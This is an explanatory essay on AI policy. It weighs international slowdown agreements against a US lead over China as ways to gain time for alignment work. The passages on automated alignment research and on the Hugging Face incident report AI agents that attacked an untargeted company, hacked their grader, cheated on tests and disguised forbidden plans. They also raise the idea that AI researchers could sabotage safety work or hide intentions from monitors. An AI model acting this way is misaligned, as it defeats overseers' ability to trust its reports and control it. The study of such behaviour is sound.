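# International cooperation and a lead over rivals as two ways to gain time before superintelligence

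## Two ways to gain time, and why time is wanted

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers fear that they may succeed before anyone knows how to make it safe. If that fear is justified, more time could prevent a catastrophe. There are two main proposals for gaining time. The first is for the states that could build superintelligence to agree to slow down together. The second is for one bloc, in practice the United States and its allies, to get so far ahead that it can slow down alone and still build superintelligence first.

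Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually measured in months.

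### Why capability may outrun safety

Training a modern AI model adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can read off from the weights why the model did a particular thing or what it would do in circumstances unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. They point out that even easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to the people they work for. Automated AI research could make matters worse by speeding up capability progress. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for such automation run from 2028 to 2033, and think that substantially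 superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. The same automation could speed up safety work, but Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, it still matters how long they have to do it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US firm Anthropic, thinks the acceleration has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable.

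It is less clear how many researchers share the worry than its advocates sometimes suggest. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a large minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

### The two arguments in outline

Advocates of an international agreement and advocates of a lead over rivals both believe that superintelligence without alignment risks an irreversible disaster, and that a race leaves too little time for alignment. They disagree about how to gain more time.

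The argument for an agreement runs:

1. Each rival hurries because it fears that another will arrive first.
2. If every rival able to build superintelligence limits its speed, none of them falls behind by going slower.
3. The rivals can check on one another well enough to trust the arrangement, and together they can stop outsiders from overtaking them.
4. So they can hold development back until safety work catches up.

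The argument for a lead runs:

1. Rivals will not make such an agreement, or will break it once superintelligence looks near.
2. One bloc can get well ahead of every rival.
3. When its systems become dangerous, that bloc can slow down and put the time into safety, stopping short of the point where a rival would overtake it.
4. So it still arrives first, and with a safer system than it could have built in a close race.

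An agreement could in principle last as long as necessary, potentially decades according to Scher and colleagues. A lead gives only a fixed number of months, and Carlsmith notes that this may not be much time if everyone else is racing too. But the leader can act alone, without foreign signatures or inspectors. The main doubts are whether parties to an agreement could check each other's compliance, and whether a lead would be big enough and the leader would ever really use the extra time.

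### Moratorium, pacing, pause, and winning fast

Public debate often treats these policies as the same. A moratorium is a joint halt to AI development above a stated level. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

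Pacing limits the rate of capability gains without halting them, and a country can do it alone or by agreement with others. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, takes it to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. ("The frontier" is the most capable AI of the day.) Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He says companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One supporter, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count delaying a finished model's release for extra tests as pacing, since the delay does not slow the growth of capabilities.

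In a unilateral pause, one party stops on its own. Carlsmith distinguishes two cases. A developer may be "burning a lead", slowing only while it stays ahead, or "dropping out of the race", accepting that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China might gain around six months, and they see little value in it.

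Winning fast means going at full speed to the end. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying the American lead is so narrow that "every month counts".

In the argument for a lead over rivals, the lead is useful because it provides time for safety work, though the argument is often mistaken for one about simply winning the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of it in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants America to win because he fears what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence. But he also wants it to be able to "cash in" parts of its lead, for example by delaying six months at the most dangerous stage or by moving a large fraction of its compute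 to alignment. So he cares a lot about the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead. With two months, he expects the United States to race through with no margin for safety. It might well win, but it would have gained no extra time for safety work.

The two policies look almost identical until the slowdown begins. Both favour tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI companies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred "the larger, the better" from the policies on offer. A government that never decides when to start using its lead is in effect trying to win fast, even if its officials sincerely intend to slow down one day.

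### The actors

Private firms develop most advanced AI. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. 80,000 Hours divides the Chinese developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese firms publish their best models for anyone to download. Firms can adopt safety practices by themselves, but they cannot bind foreign competitors, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between firms are legally difficult and need government support.

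The US and Chinese governments are therefore central to both strategies, as possible parties to an agreement or as leader and rival. A few other states matter because they dominate the supply of advanced chips, and Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. Taiwan manufactures most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. South Korea supplies most of the specialised memory, and Japan much of the equipment and material. Advocates of a lead want these states to help keep chips from China, while advocates of an agreement want to use the same concentrated supply chain to track where the chips go.

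### How the question developed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated collaboration as a remedy for races between AI projects in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to his pages on collaboration, summarises his reasoning that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

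Amodei now says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner framed the matter as a contest between states. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that any government alarmed enough to sign would also understand what it could gain by cheating. His model was nuclear non-proliferation, in which America first led and then used its position to set rules for others. Later that year, a commission of the US Congress recommended racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme like the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The paper defines AGI as AI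 that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence might follow soon after.

Supporters of international cooperation gained a written proposal in 2025, when MIRI drafted an agreement to limit chips and research. To address the worry about cheating, MIRI proposed limits that each side could check the other was following. It conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

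In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei's essay combined cooperation with reliance on a lead, which Aschenbrenner had treated as rival strategies. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that firms in democracies then coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. In a passage that Qian quotes, he adds that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described to Lawfare a roadmap, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by opening their AI research to each other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued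 that America's advantage in compute lets it slow down without losing much strategically.

The official response in Washington was unenthusiastic. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The Chinese experts in the article thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China.

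### The case against any delay

Some critics think there is no need to gain time because AI progress is not about to accelerate uncontrollably. Noah Smith summarises their reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and that faster progress would require exponentially more compute and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the one before. On the other side, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed in a report that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. Much of that data is not public and the capability measure is Anthropic's own, so outsiders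 cannot settle the dispute. Even if Naam is right, slower progress would give safety researchers more time but would not show that they will finish their work.

A different objection is that although superintelligence is dangerous, people may die waiting for the cures it could bring. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026) develops this objection furthest, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He writes that launching it is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

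His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose people have on average 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by holding everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is this high largely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If the gain were only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

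Most advocates of delay do not propose never launching, and Bostrom's result is milder when he lets the launch date vary. Forty remaining years of life correspond to a yearly death risk of about 2.5%. On his assumptions, another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.5% of the chance of success. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, that means roughly two percentage points a year. In his model, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and typically best to wait a single-digit number of years if it is higher. For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly just before full deployment. This is much closer to Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" than to a moratorium of decades.

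Bostrom also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good, and supporters of restraint agree. Carlsmith worries that international limits would concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian regimes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their own proposed treaty, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, and losses to industry and financial markets.

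The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower, because his model counts only the interests of people now alive. He told readers on the forum LessWrong that he would not defend this as the correct stance, all things considered. The model leaves out, for instance, that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts future generations equally. It estimates that every year of delayed technology prevents an extremely large number of future lives, but still concludes that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed.

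## How much time would be enough

International cooperation or a lead over rivals can succeed only if it gains enough time to finish alignment work. Published estimates of how long that work would take range from a year or two to several decades.

### The estimates

Amodei's figure, an extra year or two, is among the lowest. In September 2026, he wrote that even that much extra time before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to advance alignment. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He still rejected a pause, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

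A day later, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, describe those years as a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a similar figure in Axios' *First look* (2026), "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

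MIRI wants governments to prepare for longer still. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they think it might not be enough. They argue for planning a halt of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments that have prepared a long halt can always shorten it. They also expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with problems that would remain after alignment, such as mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

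In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how much time politics might allow for safety work. His figures are about ten years under a strong international agreement, perhaps one to three years if the US government is determined to protect its lead, and perhaps one to nine months if a leading company acts alone. If the leading company does not take the danger seriously, there is almost no time. These are estimates of the time available, and Greenblatt does not claim that any of them would be enough to solve alignment.

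Part of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about standards. A year or two could greatly reduce a large risk and still leave more risk than Lifland would accept. But Amodei's November essay sets the same standard as Lifland, a very small risk, so there they disagree about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

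All these figures are judgements, because nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model, the best launch date depends heavily on that rate. If safety work cuts the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly cuts the risk at all, waiting achieves little while people go on dying of other causes, so an early launch is again better, unless the risk is so high that he would never launch. The best wait is longest at rates in between, where each year still helps but a few years are not enough. Two people could therefore agree about today's risk and still recommend very different delays.

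### Calendar time and work done

A pause can gain much less time than its length suggests. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates from modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day trial period would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration. All of these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

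Lifland estimates a far smaller gain from another kind of pause. If a company delays a large training run by six weeks but continues its other research, he expects dangerous capabilities to arrive only two or three days later. He suspects his model slightly underestimates the delay, but the time gained would still be much less than six weeks.

How much safety work fits into a month can vary just as widely. Suppose that alignment needs 20 years of work at the pace of today's researchers, and that AI makes the work 20 times faster. It would then take one calendar year. This may be why people who expect AI to do much of the research can be content with a short delay. But some of the work may not speed up, for instance because experiments take a long time to run or because humans must check the results. If that share is s and AI does the rest k times faster, N years of work take

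N × (s + (1 − s)/k)

calendar years. With N = 20, k = 20 and s = 10%, the answer is 2.9 years. Making the AI 100 times faster than humans only brings it down to about 2.2, because the slow tenth takes two years by itself.

Automating safety research does not help much if automation speeds up capability research by the same factor. Developers would do more safety work each month but have fewer months before reaching the dangerous level of capability, so the total amount of safety work would not increase. A slowdown can increase that total by letting AI systems keep working on safety while developers hold capability back.

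The share of the work that stays slow depends largely on how far people can trust their AI researchers, because they have to check more of the work at human speed when they trust the AI less. In ordinary programming, a test often exposes a mistake within minutes, but a mistake in alignment research may stay hidden until someone relies on the flawed work to control a system too powerful to correct. An AI researcher with aims of its own might also hold back its best ideas or deliberately leave a flaw in a safety method.

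Scher and colleagues doubt that AI companies can escape this problem. Early human-level systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them is dangerous. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or misaligned in a way that still lets humans get useful work out of them. Scher and colleagues think that neither is likely and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today.

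### What automated researchers have achieved

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on automated alignment research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked the model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models with two to seven billion weights. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

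For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The copies shared their results and tried again. A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Scores from three to five public tests were averaged so that failure on any one test made the overall score zero. The copies could not train the small model to imitate Claude or any other stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

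The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on tests the copies had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour, found less bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting from a human idea did not improve Claude's results.

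This comparison favours Claude in several ways. Anthropic reports in its summary that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and see the result as support for a division of labour in which AI finds promising methods and humans refine them.

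Another part of the study is closer to what companies would need during a slowdown. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri's audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. That is impressive for a weaker model correcting a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was directly trying to raise the Petri score, so the score may overstate how much Opus 4.8's behaviour improved elsewhere.

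Monitors also caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most cases an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but some agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. General ability may also have declined. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten tasks, by around ten points on half of them, but the tests were too small to show whether the drops were real.

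The choice of problems is the study's most important limitation for estimating how much time would be enough. Public tests already existed for all ten failures, so Claude could find out automatically within an hour whether an idea had worked. Other failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and some may show up only when an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

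An earlier Anthropic project came closer to open research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, a small version of the problem humans will face with superintelligence. The agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues also say there are far more promising alignment ideas than people to test them. If so, automated researchers could save a great deal of time even without original ideas. Both projects make a large speed-up plausible for work that a computer can grade, but they don't show how much of alignment is work of that kind.

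### When to slow down

A month gained shortly before AI becomes dangerous may be more useful than a month gained years earlier. Researchers can then study models that resemble the dangerous ones, which is why Amodei favours slowing down now but saw little point in it in 2023. They also have better AI assistants, so they can get more done in the month. Timing matters especially for a country relying on a lead, because it can use each month of the lead only once. Bostrom's advice to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly follows similar reasoning.

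Scher and colleagues say that a government that waits for the ideal time to stop may miss it, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Stopping is also much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model, because governments must then control how people run it as well as control training, and this requires more intrusive inspection. A model that can do AI research may also find more efficient algorithms, which would undo limits on hardware. While governments wait, companies install more chips, and states may begin to build secret facilities.

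In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, any slowdown meant to come before such systems has to start almost immediately.

Lifland wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. An early pause would gain some time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

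The argument for waiting to slow down is strongest for a leader acting alone with a few months to use. It is weaker for an agreement, which could last for years and takes time to negotiate. In either case, slowing down too late is the worse mistake, because there may be no chance to correct it. Slowing down too early gives up benefits and uses up time while there is less to learn from the models.

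### Does a pause end in a jump?

A common objection is that a pause only stores up progress. Suppose governments forbid large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the ban ends, developers can use all the new chips and algorithms at once. Capability might then advance as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in years, and safety researchers would lose the chance to learn from the models in between.

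Better algorithms alone could produce a large jump in capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years of unrestricted research would reduce it by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run just below that limit would then produce roughly what a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces today, so capability would rise even if everyone obeyed the limit. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself equaled about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

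Lifland's low estimate for a six-week training delay during which research continues supports the objection too.

Supporters of a long halt answer that governments should restrict research as well as hardware, so the moratorium Scher and colleagues drafted covers both. The research ban would need to cover only a narrow field, since they think probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their plan still allows existing chips to be used and new ones to be made under supervision, so some stored computing capacity would remain.

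Governments can also lift the limits gradually. Larsen and his co-authors imagine companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", according to Axios. If each increase is small, and researchers study the new models before the next increase, companies put the stored chips and algorithms to use over years.

Even a full jump would not make a pause worthless, because developers would reach the dangerous level no sooner than they would have without it, and safety researchers would have had the extra years. But those researchers would lose practice on the intermediate models, which on Amodei's view is most of what makes the time valuable. The objection therefore counts heavily against a short ban that covers only training, and much less against a broad slowdown that ends in small steps. Such a slowdown may not end that way, however, because if an agreement collapses and its members start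 racing again, nobody will release the stored capacity slowly.

### Evidence that enough time has passed

To judge whether it has had enough time, Scher and colleagues suggest that a government look for a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and for established agreement about which methods would work on superintelligence. Counting years cannot settle the question. The field's record matters because good test results can mislead. A method deserves more confidence if it works on tests its developers never aimed at, in models larger than those they tried it on, and after further training for other purposes. Chen and colleagues checked the first two and left the third for later.

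Tests can only find failures that somebody has thought to look for, so it would also be reassuring if researchers could correctly predict how the next model would misbehave. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack suggest that they cannot yet.

Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Lifland expects disputes about this, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He still prefers that the government be able to block a model, since companies would otherwise weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

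If AI systems have done much of the safety research, the government will need evidence about those systems as well. Anthropic's monitors could catch cheating partly because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not. If the monitors later find no cheating, the systems may have become honest or just better at hiding it.

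## How large the American lead over China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at four to nine months. Even nine months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and far less than the decade of delay in *AI 2040*. But some of these estimates cover only one kind of skill, and new policies could lengthen or shorten the lead.

### Measuring a lead in months

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how long ago an American company released a model as good as China's best, because nobody can yet observe how long China will take to match today's best American model. This works as long as China keeps advancing at the pace America did. If China is eight months behind and new export controls halve its speed, the measured lead would still be eight months, but China would need sixteen months to reach the present American level.

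The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, publishes some of the most careful measurements. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. Its method treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

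p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. On one competition mathematics test, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, so it can no longer distinguish them. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and CAISI fixed its list of tests before it knew the results.

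Popular leaderboards can mislead in the same way. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead. It had just beaten the best public American models at designing web pages and similar coding work on the Arena leaderboard. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published tests of its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, which the best American models did about 20 times. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China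 AI Competition*, Chris McGuire takes these results to mean that Kimi K3 was closer to six months behind in hacking.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. War on the Rocks cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap on Arena fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a record low of around 3%. These percentages do not convert into months, because when the leading models score close together, a 3% gap may represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

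### The estimates side by side

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, bases its estimate on historical trends. ChinaTalk starts from measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, and 80,000 Hours uses dozens of AI tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. Epoch AI and UK AISI have published narrower estimates, and the security firm Recorded Future (2025) provides an older one for comparison.

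| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 | Chinese and open models with the frontier | about 8 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, all fields | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking only | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with closed ones | 4 |
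| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Best Chinese with best US models | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Best Chinese with best US models | 6–7, or 8–9 with unreleased models |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese with US models | 3–6 |

The lowest recent figures measure something narrower than a national lead. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The other low figures cover only hacking, which relies heavily on coding, the area where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States.

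A country's lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks when the country releases a better model and grows until the next one. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind when it came out. If no better Chinese model had followed for two months while American companies kept improving theirs, the lag would have grown to about eight months.

All these estimates date models by their release. American companies often withhold their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this is its author's personal estimate. Unreleased models matter most for a strategy that relies on a lead, because they would be dangerous first.

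Kimi K3 did not end the American lead, and there is little sign that China is steadily catching up. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months in 2025, but the difference between the estimates may reflect different methods more than a growing lead.

A more direct measure of the lead is how long China takes to match a particular American model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use an equally capable model by the end of the year, a lag of about eight months. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang also predicted a Chinese equivalent before the end of 2026.

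### From compute to months

A lead in compute can also be converted into months. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, though it cites only forthcoming work for the figure. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year, and China always has a tenth of America's. China will then reach America's present level of compute after

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years,

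or about 17 months. The observed lag is only about half as long.

Part of the difference comes from better algorithms. When China reaches today's American level of compute, it will be using newer methods than American companies use now, so it will match today's American models earlier than the calculation suggests. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gap amounts to a lead of about 10 months. IFP thinks efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, which would reduce the lead to about 7 months or less. Both results assume that Chinese methods improve as fast as American ones, whether through China's own research or by learning from the United States.

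The American lead also depends on how much of its compute each country puts into its largest training run. If China put in 30% and America 10%, a tenfold national advantage would shrink to 3.3-fold in that run. At fivefold yearly growth, that is a lead of 9 months instead of 17. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts American compute at five times China's but expects a lead of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

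However, China cannot close the gap just by concentrating on one big training run, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that come first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The size of that stage is therefore a poor guide to a company's total effort.

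Another explanation for the short lag is fast-following, which means advancing more cheaply by learning from the leader. A follower can read published research, imitate the leader's models or steal its secrets. ChinaTalk reports IFP's calculation that leading American companies have 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is six and a half months shorter, which IFP attributes to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk thinks other forms of fast-following help too. For example, training data and practice tasks often become much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following.

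That estimate depends on how one converts compute into time. Treating a 16-fold gap as 13 months implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute would grow 50-fold, and the same gap would equal only eight and a half months. That would leave only about two months to attribute to fast-following. IFP also checked its figure against experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, but ChinaTalk calls such evidence scarce.

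Chinese companies might instead use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 are more efficient.

### Where China's chips come from

America's advantage is much larger in making chips than in using them. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have blocked ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 US rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled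 parts or slower substitutes. IFP wants governments to extend the ban on chipmaking machines to older deep-ultraviolet ones, which some Chinese factories can still buy.

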